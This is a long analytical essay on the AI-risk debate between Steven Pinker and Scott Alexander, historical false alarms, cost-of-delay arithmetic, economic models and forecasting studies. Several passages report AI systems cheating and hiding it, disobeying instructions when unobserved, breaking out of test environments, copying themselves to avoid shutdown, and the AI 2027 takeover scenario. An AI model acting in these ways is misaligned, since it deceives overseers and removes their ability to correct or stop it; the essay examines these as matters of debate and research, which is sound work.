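Mounk's guest, the AI entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan, has suggested that AI may already have reached something like general intelligence, yet he puts the risk of extinction "right up there" with aliens landing tomorrow. The comparison somewhat understates the risk from AI, since companies are spending billions of dollars to develop it. But Kaplan's position is consistent, because someone can accept everything Alexander says about capability and still reject his conclusion about danger.

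### Understanding an instruction and caring about it

Pinker also finds the paperclip story incoherent. He doubts that a system could be clever enough to defeat humanity but too stupid to realise that nobody wanted the whole world turned into paperclips. He thinks that working out what people mean is part of being intelligent. Language models partly support his view, since a chatbot asked to help a paperclip factory increase its output will normally assume that it shouldn't kill people to do so.

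However, a system can understand what people want without caring about it, just as people who know why evolution gave them a sweet tooth still buy sweeteners. In Robbins's summary, Alexander believes that a machine can have goals beyond those its builders intended. Such a system might understand its instructions perfectly and still disregard them when nobody is watching. Mounk observes that AI systems often cheat and can hide what they have done. If a system hides its cheating, that suggests it can represent what people would object to, and that its misbehaviour isn't a simple misunderstanding.

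A more intelligent system should therefore misunderstand its instructions less often, but it could also be more effective at deliberately disobeying them and harder to catch. Which effect matters more depends on the goals the system acquires in training, and we can't determine those from either Pinker's or Alexander's account of intelligence.

In his long reply, Pinker also finds a practical reason for calm in AI's dependence on people to make its chips and generate its electricity. According to Robbins, Alexander expects people to hand over this control themselves. *AI 2027* describes one way this could happen. In a passage that Pinker (2026) quotes in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, the AI covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels before attacking people. By then, it would no longer depend on them. But the scenario assumes that people would let the AI build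 an independent industrial economy, or be unable to stop it, and they would have many chances to notice.

### Checking the old predictions

Alexander's letter compares several of Pinker's past statements about language models with Alexander's own. Alexander chose which statements to include, so the comparison may be unflattering to Pinker, but it still gives a clearer record than most disputes about AI do.

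| Forecaster and date | Prediction | What had happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pinker, 2019 | Doubted that AI would become more intelligent than it was around the time of GPT-2 | It became far more capable |
| Alexander, 2022 | GPT-4, GPT-5 and later models would avoid GPT-3's simple mistakes | Correct for the mistakes under discussion |
| Pinker, 2022 | Guessed that they wouldn't | Wrong |
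| Pinker, 2023 | "I doubt it will improve exponentially" | Wrong on some measures, arguable on others |

The 2022 argument was about questions that a small child could answer. Marcus had found that GPT-2 and GPT-3 couldn't work out how many trophies were on a table after someone put down two and then added another, but GPT-4 could. By October 2026, Alexander could cite an unreleased OpenAI model that he says solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The following month, a mathematician at Anthropic said he believed he had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an equally famous problem, while working with the company's Claude chatbot. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* describes that claim as unverified. Even if the proof is wrong, models have improved a great deal since they failed to add one trophy to two.

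Pinker's doubt about exponential improvement is harder to judge. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, put GPT-4 at about 126 and GPT-6 Astra at 167, according to its publisher, Epoch AI. Since late 2024 the best score has risen roughly linearly, not exponentially. But METR, a research group that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, has found that this length doubles every few months, which is exponential growth. Pinker may be right by the first measure, but his example no longer holds. He had pointed out that AI couldn't infer that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon.

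Marcus's examples have also aged badly, but his broader argument is harder to test. He took language models' blunders as a sign that they lacked a kind of understanding that people have. Alexander replied that larger models would stop making them. They did stop, but developers had also trained models to reason step by step and given them tools such as calculators and search engines, so the improvement doesn't show that size alone was enough. *Gary Marcus*, a page in an index of Alexander's blog, lists a post in which Alexander announced that, after three months, he had won a three-year bet on AI progress. A bettor's own announcement is weak evidence, and he deserves more credit for his forecast about GPT-4.

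Alexander's own riskier forecasts remain unresolved. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, gave 2027 as its authors' most likely year, although their median estimates were somewhat later. Pinker pointed out in late November 2026 that 2027 was about six weeks away. A peaceful 2027 would count against the authors' view of how fast AI was advancing, but it wouldn't refute the scenario's ending, because the passage Pinker quoted sets the extermination in mid-2030.

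Pinker also notes that Alexander has put the chance of human extinction through AI at between one in five and one in three, without giving dates. The lower figure comes from *My AI Opinions* (June 2026). Robbins reports a range of 25 to 30 percent and quotes Pinker's reply, "moods with decimal points". That criticism applies to most p(doom) figures, but also to Pinker's description of most doom scenarios as "preposterous", because it too implies a probability.

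Alexander was right and Pinker was wrong about whether AI systems would keep improving. That is a reason to take Alexander's next forecast of AI capability seriously. It is much weaker evidence about whether capable systems will seek power, because we can't infer a model's goals from its ability to add up trophies.

### What each man gave up

Pinker admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become and failed to foresee how recklessly companies would release their products, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese report on his September letter. He takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly constrained AI agents seriously, and wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight, legal liability and human control.

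The second admission may matter more than the first. The argument that AI will be safe because sensible engineers will test it depends on companies employing such engineers and listening to them. If companies are more reckless than Pinker expected, he has less reason to rely on ordinary engineering caution, even if he is right about everything else.

Alexander conceded less, perhaps because events had favoured him. He admitted that progress will eventually level off, and said his theory linking the size of AI models to the number of neurons in animals was speculative. He also agreed with Pinker that live debates are a bad way to find the truth.

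Robbins finds that the two men agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it. Alexander's opposition to a ban seems conditional, though, because Robbins also reports that Alexander sees only two acceptable futures, one in which alignment research succeeds and one with a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours. He wants limits on computing power and, according to IT之家, international agreements to slow AI down. Pinker's safeguards include making companies pay for harm and creating an industry body with state backing. A government could adopt both sets of measures, but only Alexander's are meant to delay more capable systems.

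They also argued about whether AI could suffer, which is a separate question from whether it is dangerous. Robbins says that Pinker called concern for a machine's suffering "depraved", while Alexander compared sceptics to surgeons who once operated on infants without anaesthetic.

### The duel Pinker refused

Pinker refused to debate because he considers formal debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". In his view, they reduce a complicated question to two sides and reward clever put-downs, and the choice of audience can bias the vote. He had taken part in only one, alongside the writer Matt Ridley against Malcolm Gladwell and Alain de Botton. Gladwell opened by calling Pinker's hair effeminate. Pinker's side won, so his criticism of the format is more credible than a loser's would be. He added that bets should be about verifiable predictions, not about who persuades an audience.

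Alexander didn't dispute any of this, because he wanted the debate for a different reason. He thought Pinker's public writing on AI had been dishonourable, and he wanted to read it aloud to him on a stage and ask "Really? Really?" after each sentence. He joked that he had proposed a debate only because California law forbids duels. The serious argument for confronting someone live is that the audience will see him avoid an awkward question that he could ignore in print.

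Alexander accused Pinker of making or helping to spread claims that people fear AI because they are male, paranoid or have unconventional lifestyles. Pinker apologised for any unintended offence, praised Alexander's brilliance and integrity, and replied that he attacks ideas, not people. But in the 2023 statement published by Marginal Revolution, he criticised how a group of people think, saying that those worried about AI shared "a bad epistemic habit" with parts of the rationalist and effective altruist communities. Alexander could reasonably take that personally. Even if Pinker had been rude, though, his arguments about intelligence would be no weaker.

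Letters suited the subject better than a live debate would have, because Alexander could set out old predictions and cite research on common factors, and Pinker had time to write a reply that takes almost an hour to read. They made the most progress on AI capability, where Pinker conceded that he had been wrong. They made much less on motives. Attacking the picture of AI as an alpha male doesn't address the view that AI will seek power for practical reasons, and Alexander's successful forecasts don't show that this view is right.

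Pinker's remark about bets suggests a better way to continue. He and Alexander could predict whether more capable models will break out of their test environments more or less often than earlier ones. If Pinker is right that intelligence includes understanding what people want, break-outs should become rarer, as long as training also makes the models act on that understanding. If Alexander is right, break-outs could become more frequent, or merely harder to spot. The two would therefore have to agree beforehand on how testers should look for hidden break-outs. Otherwise, if testers found fewer, Pinker could take that as reassurance and Alexander could attribute it to better concealment.

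## Past alarms, the burden of proof and the cost of delay

Steven Pinker's complaint about a "drumbeat of doom" is part of an older argument that people have always feared new technology and have usually been wrong. In "Why AI Will Save the World", on the website of his firm a16z, Marc Andreessen makes the stronger claim that every technology that mattered, from electric lighting to the internet, set off a moral panic in which people expected it to destroy society or the world.

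Many technologies frightened people, but few made them expect the end of the world. Victorian doctors warned that the jolting of trains could drive passengers insane. New Yorkers in 1889 feared the electric wires above their streets, which had killed several people. The railway scare shows that experts can endorse a silly theory, but it is a poor guide to warnings of catastrophe. A fairer test would use serious alarms raised by people who had studied the subject.

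### Famine, ozone and asbestos

The optimists' best example is Paul Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford University. In his 1968 book *The Population Bomb*, he predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did. Famines killed several million people in that decade, far fewer than he predicted. The world's population has more than doubled since he wrote, and farmers have used fertiliser, irrigation and better varieties of wheat and rice to feed it.

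In 1980 the economist Julian Simon offered to bet that raw materials would become cheaper. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and bought $200 worth of each on paper. If the $1,000 basket cost more in 1990, after inflation, Simon would pay them the difference, and if it cost less they would pay him. All five metals became cheaper in real terms, and Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

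Simon won fairly, but he was also lucky. The economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski later reran the bet from different starting years since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won more often than not. Simon's reasoning has held up better than the result of the bet. When something becomes scarce, its price rises, so people look for more of it, use less or switch to a substitute. This works well for shortages, which develop slowly enough for people to respond, but it is less reassuring about sudden disasters.

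Other alarms were sound. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, chemicals then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers disputed this. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed on a treaty to phase the chemicals down. A presentation by the health network CHE (2013) cites a United Nations estimate that the treaty prevented 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts. Those figures come from models because nobody could observe a world without the treaty.

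In 1898, British factory inspectors described the harm that asbestos dust did to workers, but Britain didn't ban the last kinds of asbestos until 1999. According to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, hundreds of thousands of people have died of mesothelioma, a cancer caused by breathing in the fibres. The disease usually takes decades to appear, so by the time doctors could prove the danger beyond dispute, many more workers had already inhaled a fatal dose.

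### Counting the false alarms

Anyone can pick examples to suit their side, so a count would be more useful. The European Environment Agency attempted one in *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, a two-volume study of how governments had responded to possible hazards. For the 2001 volume, the editors invited industry representatives to suggest precautions that had proved unnecessary, but found no example strong enough to include.

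The 2013 volume looked harder. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, searched the literature, interviewed experts and collected 88 cases that critics had called false alarms. They accepted a case only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67 percent or more, that the risk wasn't real. Only four cases passed:

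- the American campaign to vaccinate everyone against swine flu in 1976
- American warning labels on the sweetener saccharin
- American regulators' reluctance to allow the irradiation of food
- a 1971 decision to plant extra corn in case a crop disease returned

About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks, such as acid rain, and in another third the science was still unsettled. Most of the rest were alarms that no regulator had acted on, or cases where critics had considered only one of several dangers.

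Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with warnings that people wrongly ignored, but their evidence doesn't establish this. Their 88 cases came mostly from four books and lists by other writers, so they aren't a sample of all the alarms people have raised. Their definition of a false alarm also leaves out some of the optimists' best examples. They exclude the groundless fear that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism because no government restricted the vaccine, even though the fear led many British parents not to vaccinate their children.

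Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticised an earlier version of the count for classifying risks as real when nobody had demonstrated any harm. For example, regulators often make deliberately pessimistic assumptions about how much of a chemical people absorb, and he objected to treating these as facts. The unsettled cases may also change category. Hansen and Tickner classed mobile phones as unsettled, but a 2024 review for the World Health Organization found that phones probably don't cause brain cancer.

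Four out of 88 is about 5 percent. False alarms make up about 12 percent if we count only those four and the roughly 29 risks that Hansen and Tickner considered real. The count shows that many of the dangers critics list as imaginary are real, but neither percentage is a reliable base rate for a new alarm.

The swine flu case shows how a reasonable alarm can go wrong. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at an American army base fell ill with a virus resembling the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, and one of them died. Experts believed that no new strain of flu had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. The government set aside $135 million for vaccines, far less than the $7 billion that the 1957 pandemic had cost. About 40 million people were vaccinated. The epidemic never came, but the vaccination campaign caused some deaths. One adviser had suggested making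 the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of danger. Officials thought it would then be too late to distribute it, and people make the same argument for acting early on AI.

### The year-2000 fault and the prevention paradox

People who think AI warnings are exaggerated often compare them to warnings about the year-2000 computer fault, or Y2K. To save memory, programmers had stored years as two digits, so a computer might read "00" as 1900 and miscalculate a pension or shut down. Companies and governments spent several hundred billion dollars on repairs, by common estimates, and very little went wrong on January 1, 2000.

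This is an example of the prevention paradox, in which heeding a warning removes the evidence that it was right. The day would have been quiet if the repairs had averted a disaster, but also if there had never been much danger. Someone who knows only that it was quiet can't tell which explanation is correct.

Other evidence can help, though. Engineers had set the clocks forward on unrepaired computers and watched some fail, so the fault was real. A hospital laboratory in Sheffield, in northern England, missed the fault in its computer, which miscalculated the ages of more than 150 pregnant women and so gave them the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. But Italy and Russia started their repairs late and spent far less than the United States, yet had few serious problems. This suggests that some of the American spending was unnecessary, although those countries relied less on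 computers and could use repairs that international software companies had already made. The warning was probably right about the fault, but the versions where planes fell out of the sky probably overstated the damage it would cause.

The prevention paradox is easiest to resolve when people can test for a fault in advance or compare places that acted with places that didn't. If careful work prevented an AI catastrophe, we couldn't compare our world with one that had gone without the precautions. People would have to rely on tests of particular systems, as the Y2K engineers did, but those engineers knew exactly which fault to look for.

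### Telling a sound warner from a crank

Governments have to judge a warning before they know whether it is right. Richard Clarke, a White House counter-terrorism official who had warned about al-Qaeda before the attacks of September 2001, wrote *Warnings* (2017) with R. P. Eddy to help them do so. Clarke and Eddy use the name Cassandra, after the princess in Greek myth whose true prophecies nobody believed, for someone whose accurate warning is ignored. *Cultivating Cassandras*, in The Pennsylvania Gazette, gives the example of Ivor van Heerden, whose storm-surge models showed that the New Orleans levees couldn't withstand a hurricane as powerful as Katrina, which flooded the city in 2005.

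Clarke told Big Think that he and Eddy assess four things: the person giving the warning, the decision-maker, the issue and the critics. In MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings*, he describes a credible warner as a recognised expert who works from data and asks other experts to prove the warning wrong. The other three criteria mainly concern why people ignore good warnings. Leaders may have "first occurrence syndrome", refusing to believe in a disaster because nothing like it has happened before. They may each assume that somebody else is responsible. Or they may doubt the danger because they dislike the remedy, such as a new tax or regulation.

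These are sensible things to check, but Clarke and Eddy drew them largely from warnings that came true. To find out whether the checks separate good warnings from bad ones, someone would have to apply them to warnings that failed as well. Ehrlich, for example, would do rather well, because he was a professor of biology, used data on population and food, and invited refutation by accepting Simon's bet. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018) makes a similar criticism, that Clarke and Eddy are better than average at choosing warnings to investigate but don't convincingly explain how they choose.

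Clarke's own forecast isn't reassuring either. According to MIT News, he said the sea could rise 6 to 9 metres by 2050 or 2075. Even 6 metres by 2075 would require an average rise of about 10 centimetres a year from the time he spoke, roughly 20 times the recent rate.

The criteria give a mixed result when applied to AI. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are recognised experts on how AI systems learn, but not on how governments would respond to a disaster. They can cite experiments in which models misbehave, but they have no data on superintelligence, which doesn't exist. Clarke and Eddy's own candidate for a Cassandra on AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky, has no formal qualifications in the field. The optimists deserve the same scrutiny. A critic who replies only that AI has never killed everyone before is showing first occurrence syndrome.

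### What people can learn from having survived

Nobody would be left to record a human extinction, so the fact that it has never happened is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. Suppose a thousand civilizations each develop a technology with a 50 percent chance of wiping them out. About 500 survive, and historians in each can truthfully write that technology has never destroyed their people. They would have written the same if the technology had been safe. Philosophers disagree about whether these historians can learn anything about the risk from their own survival, but they clearly can't estimate it in the usual way, by counting past disasters.

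Even without this selection problem, the human record is short. If each of 100 major inventions had carried a separate 1 percent risk of killing everyone, humanity would have had a 37 percent chance of surviving them all. At 10 percent each, the chance would have been about one in 38,000. So humanity's survival is strong evidence that major inventions don't usually carry a 10 percent risk of extinction, but it can't rule out a 1 percent risk.

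Optimists can answer that the selection argument could be used to defend any alarm. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a physics experiment near Geneva, because he thought it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. He too could have argued that nobody would have survived to record an earlier disaster of that kind. The objection is right, because the selection problem weakens one reason for confidence without giving any reason for fear. People who raise an alarm still have to explain how the disaster would happen and give evidence for each step.

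Physicists had a good reply to the black hole theory. Cosmic rays have been hitting dense stars for billions of years with more energy than the collider can produce, and astronomers can still see those stars. That evidence doesn't depend on whether humans survived. Nobody has found a comparable natural experiment for superintelligence.

Optimists can also point out that no technology has killed a tenth or a half of humanity, a disaster that would have left survivors. If powerful technologies often came close to killing everyone, we might expect some of them to have done so. This is the strongest form of the argument from history, but it is less convincing if AI becomes dangerous only once it can outwit the people controlling it, because earlier systems would then cause few deaths.

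A similar difficulty arises with warnings about particular AI models. In 2019 OpenAI withheld its full GPT-2 language model for fear of misuse, and later released it without any disaster. In a post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compares such episodes to people trying ever larger doses of an unknown drug. A cautious friend warns them before they take 100 milligrams, then 250, then 500, and each time they are fine. They call him a fraud, take 1,000 milligrams and die. Alexander concludes that someone who expects a disaster eventually, and warns that it might happen now, has not made a failed prediction if it doesn't happen yet.

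That depends on how confident the friend was. If he gave each dose a 5 percent chance of being fatal, he should have expected three safe doses. If he said 50 percent each time, his estimate implied only a one-in-eight chance that all three would be safe, and they should trust him less. People who warn about every new model can therefore lose credibility, but only to the extent that they sounded sure.

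### Who has to prove what

In an interview summarized in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023), the economist Tyler Cowen says that people who fear AI need more convincing arguments and are too willing to reduce freedom and strengthen the state to prevent an uncertain danger. He gave his reasons more fully in Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023).

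Cowen argues that nobody can predict the long-run effects of a radical technology. Nobody in Gutenberg's time foresaw that the printing press would help bring about both the scientific revolution and the wars of religion. He concludes that every detailed story about AI's future is unlikely, including the one in which it kills everybody, and that "radical agnosticism is the correct response". He also thinks long discussions make people too gloomy, because it is easier to imagine how things might go wrong than how millions of people would prevent that.

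Since the Second World War, most Americans have lived in physical safety and without radical technological change. Cowen expects this unusual period to end whatever they do about AI. If America holds back, he argues, it may face the same upheaval without the benefits, while China builds the technology instead. He has funded some work on alignment, but he concludes that "we should take the plunge".

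Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to argue that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. Suppose astronomers saw a starship a hundred miles long approaching the Earth. We would know almost nothing about what its crew wanted, but we would still worry. We also couldn't list a hundred things the aliens might do, only one of which was killing us, and call the risk 1 percent, because that figure would depend on how many harmless possibilities we had listed.

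Alexander also shows how easily people can choose a base rate to suit their argument. An optimist can say that none of about a hundred major inventions has wiped out humanity, so the base rate for extinction is close to zero. A pessimist can answer that a more intelligent species of human ancestor arose about a dozen times and wiped out the one before each time, so the rate is close to 100 percent. The pessimist's history is doubtful, since some of those species lived alongside each other for hundreds of thousands of years and others may have evolved gradually into their successors. But the example still shows that people need to justify a comparison before using its base rate.

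Alexander is right that uncertainty isn't evidence of safety. But his rule that, when we know nothing about a statement, we should give it a 50 percent probability makes the answer depend on how we divide up the possibilities, which is the mistake he found in the argument about the starship. If we know nothing about an object's colour, for example, we can't give 50 percent each to red, blue and green. His estimate at the time, a 33 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction, has to rest on evidence about AI and not on uncertainty alone.

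He also gives less attention to Cowen's better argument, that refusing to develop AI is dangerous too. But if radical uncertainty counts against the warnings, it also counts against Cowen's optimism. Cowen expects the good effects of AI to considerably outweigh the bad, which is a prediction about the long-run effects of a radical technology. If nobody can make such predictions, he can't know that going ahead with AI is wise.

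Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* offers a more careful way to put the burden of proof on the people who raise the alarm. It argues that claims of a large near-term threat to humanity's survival start out implausible, and that nobody has offered enough evidence to make them likely. This argument requires a reason for starting with a low probability, but it doesn't treat ignorance as safety. Supporters of precaution put the burden on the other side. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* criticises scientists who wait for very strong evidence before accepting that something is harmful, a delay that killed people in the case of asbestos.

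A court has to give a verdict, so it needs a rule for who wins when neither side can prove its case. Governments can instead compare how bad each mistake would be. In another post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander calls technology "a great bet" but says that nobody should stake everything on a bet, however good. A country that tries ten ordinary technologies can lose on some and still come out ahead, but extinction would leave nobody to benefit from the next success. That is a reason to demand more evidence of safety for AI than for a new train, though it doesn't determine how much benefit to give up to get that evidence.

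### What a year's delay would cost

Andreessen's claim that delay kills is easy to put into rough numbers. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent half of those deaths, roughly the share caused by heart disease, strokes and cancer, a year's delay would mean 30 million deaths that AI could have prevented.

Extinction would kill everyone alive, about 8.2 billion people. The 30 million deaths from a year's delay are 0.37 percent of that number, so the delay would save more lives on average than it lost only if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.37 percentage points, say from 10 percent to 9.5 percent.

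The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Lives lost through delay | Cut in extinction risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| The original figures | 30 million | 0.37 points |
| AI could prevent a tenth of deaths | 6 million | 0.07 points |
| AI could prevent all deaths | 60 million | 0.73 points |
| AI would still have a 10 percent chance of killing everyone after the delay | 27 million | 0.33 points |
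| The delay lasts ten years | 300 million | 3.7 points |
| 100 billion future people also count | 30 million | 0.03 points |

In the fourth row, the cost falls because some of the people whom AI would have cured would have died in the catastrophe anyway.

Counting years of life instead of lives also changes the break-even point, since most people who die in a given year are old. If a cure gave each of them another 15 years, while the average person alive had 45 years left, the break-even point would fall to about 0.12 points. But if AI could stop ageing altogether, everybody would have a very long life to lose, whether through delay or extinction, and the break-even point would return to 0.37.

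A pause might also delay fewer cures than this calculation assumes. Hospitals could keep using existing AI while companies stopped building more powerful systems, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect new capabilities to take years to reach patients even without a pause. If a pause delayed only a tenth of the medical benefit, a cut of 0.04 points would be enough.

The hardest thing to estimate is how much a one-year delay would reduce the risk of extinction. Suppose that risk is 10 percent. If researchers used the extra year to cut it by a twentieth, it would fall by 0.5 percentage points, and the delay would be worthwhile on the original figures. If they cut it by only a fiftieth, it would fall by 0.2 points, and the delay would cause more deaths than it prevented. Someone who thinks the total risk is below 0.37 percent should reject the delay however well researchers would use the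 time, unless they also count future generations.

Delay could even increase the danger. If only careful companies paused, reckless ones might build superintelligence first. AI could also help people prevent other catastrophes, as Cowen points out. If each year without it carried a 0.1 percent chance of an extinction that AI would have prevented, a delay would have to cut AI's own risk by about 0.47 percentage points to break even. Nobody can measure the risk of extinction this precisely, so a government can't use the calculation to decide whether to pause. But it does show that two people who agree about the value of every life can still disagree about a pause, because they expect different things to happen during it.

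### Published models

Economists have modeled this trade-off in more detail. In "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024), Charles Jones of Stanford University asks how long people should run an AI that makes the economy grow by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent risk of extinction each year. In one version of his model, where every doubling of income improves people's lives by the same amount, they should run it for about 40 years. That would make them about 55 times richer, but with a one-in-three chance of killing everyone.

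The answer is much more cautious if extra income matters less and less, so that well-being approaches a ceiling. People who are already comfortable then gain little from becoming 55 times richer, but they could still lose their lives. Under a fairly standard version of this assumption, Jones finds that they should run the AI for only about four and a half years, at a total extinction risk of roughly 4 percent. But if the AI also helps them live much longer, they should again accept considerable risks, because they are risking early death for extra years of life rather than for more wealth.

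*The Economics of p(doom)* examines how much extinction risk a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster growth after AI takes over the main decisions in the economy. Under attitudes to risk that the paper considers realistic, the planner would pay a great deal to reduce even a small chance of extinction, and might refuse to develop the technology if the risk couldn't be brought to zero. The bet becomes attractive only if well-being can rise without limit, as in Jones's first version, and even then the planner would pay a lot for safety. The model leaves out accidents and deliberate misuse, and including them would strengthen the case for caution. However, the paper focuses on growth, and Jones's results suggest that longer lives are a much better reason to take the risk.

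Nick Bostrom's "Optimal Timing for Superintelligence" (2026) focuses on how superintelligence could lengthen lives. He counts only people already alive, and compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, since everyone now living will eventually die. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, but superintelligence could keep their risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, giving them about 1,400 years. Developing it would then increase their average lifespan as long as the chance of it killing them was below about 97 percent.

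That figure compares superintelligence now with no superintelligence ever, so it doesn't mean that people should refuse to wait a year for a safer version. Bostrom's fuller models allow safety to improve with time, and under many assumptions the best course in them is to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

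In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom had estimated the enormous number of people who might live if humanity survived and settled other parts of the universe. He calculated that on a utilitarian view, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. The two papers don't contradict each other, because they address different moral questions. A person who cares equally about everyone who might ever live should accept a very long delay for a small gain in safety, while a patient with a fatal disease who cares mainly about people now alive has good reason to want the technology soon.

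## What happens when the two sides try to persuade each other

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends largely on how likely catastrophe is, and well-informed people's estimates of that differ by a factor of more than a hundred. If the two sides disagree only because they haven't heard each other's best arguments, a long and serious discussion should bring them closer. Since 2022 researchers have tested this in several ways, including paying people who disagree about AI to argue with each other for weeks.

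### The persuasion tournament

Researchers from the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Of its 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters, generalists who had forecast accurately in earlier tournaments. The other 80 were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biology and other possible sources of disaster. Participants worked together in teams, and the organisers gave them an incentive to write arguments that would persuade the others.

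*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that AI experts and superforecasters didn't persuade each other much. The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. For a catastrophe short of extinction, the figures were 12 percent and 2.13 percent. The specialists were also more pessimistic than the superforecasters about nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, but the gap was much wider for AI.

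The two groups often agreed about the near future. The experts expected an AI system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters expected it in 2035. AI reached that standard in 2025, earlier than either group expected. But their five-year disagreement about the Olympiad can hardly explain why their estimates of extinction risk differed eightfold.

Critics suspected that the tournament's participants had never properly engaged. Scott Alexander wrote that many of them had probably never encountered the arguments that AI could cause human extinction, and that some of the "AI experts" might make robot arms. One participant recalled that his team exchanged fewer messages over the months. The institute designed its next study partly to test whether these critics were right.

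### Eight weeks of argument

That study, run in April and May 2023, was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together under agreed rules to find out why they disagree. It had only 22 participants, so that each could get a lot of attention. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published it in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

Eleven participants, nine of them superforecasters, were sceptics who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the tournament and had explained their reasons well. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to put the risk above 10 percent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, recommended many of them.

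Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. They had to summarise each other's views and then look for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds about the larger dispute. Between calls they argued on an online forum, where moderators stepped in if people became combative. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics also read a series of essays making the case for concern, and most of them questioned specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. The study was therefore a more thorough test of whether the case for concern persuades sceptics than of whether the sceptics' case persuades concerned people.

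The participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |
| People who raised their forecast | 5 | 0 |
| People who lowered it | 4 | 6 |

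A sixth sceptic raised a forecast, but only to correct a typing error. The sceptics' median forecast went up while their mean went down, so the group didn't clearly move in either direction. The concerned participants became less worried, but half of the six who lowered their forecasts said policy was the reason. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians and the public were taking the danger more seriously than these participants had expected. Anyone following the news that spring might have made the same adjustment without speaking to a sceptic.

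Misunderstanding doesn't explain the result either. In a survey at the end, each side listed the best arguments for both positions, and the lists largely matched. The concerned participants knew that sceptics thought it would be very hard to kill everyone, and the sceptics knew that their opponents considered alignment an unsolved technical problem. Some people still felt misunderstood, and three of the eleven concerned participants said they were dissatisfied with the sceptics as a group. Being able to recite an argument is a fairly low standard of understanding, though most public debates about AI don't meet it.

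The definition of catastrophe may have widened the gap. It covered extinction, or a collapse that kept the world's population below a million or its economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A permanent AI takeover that left a few million people alive in a functioning economy wouldn't count. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study thought extremely bad outcomes were about five times as likely as extinction, and said the focus on extinction was possibly misleading. The researchers had partly checked for this by asking about an AI disaster that killed more than 60 percent of humanity within five years. The sceptics' median rose to 1 percent, ten times their first figure, but the concerned group's was 32 percent, so the two sides disagreed about more than whether a few people would survive.

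### Measuring what would change a mind

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, most of which would be settled by 2030. They turned the most promising into 33 questions for forecasts of about ten minutes each, and studied four in more depth. To work out how much each question mattered to a person, the researchers needed three numbers: the person's current estimate of the risk, the chance they gave the event, and what their risk estimate would be if the event happened.

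Suppose Alice thinks there is a 20 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. She also sees a 35 percent chance that by 2030 an AI system will copy itself and avoid being shut down, and if it does, she will raise her estimate to 28 percent. These three numbers fix a fourth, her estimate if no system does this by 2030. Her present forecast has to be the average of the two possible later ones, weighted by how likely each is:

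0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × *x* = 20%

So *x* is about 15.7 percent. Alice expects to go up by 8 points or down by 4.3, and her average change, weighted the same way, is 5.6 points.

Percentage points work badly for very small probabilities, though. A sceptic who goes from 0.1 to 0.2 percent has doubled their estimate, which seems more significant than a change from 15 to 18 percent. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore used a logarithmic measure of how much uncertainty an answer would remove. A person's uncertainty about an event with probability *p* is

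H(*p*) = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*)

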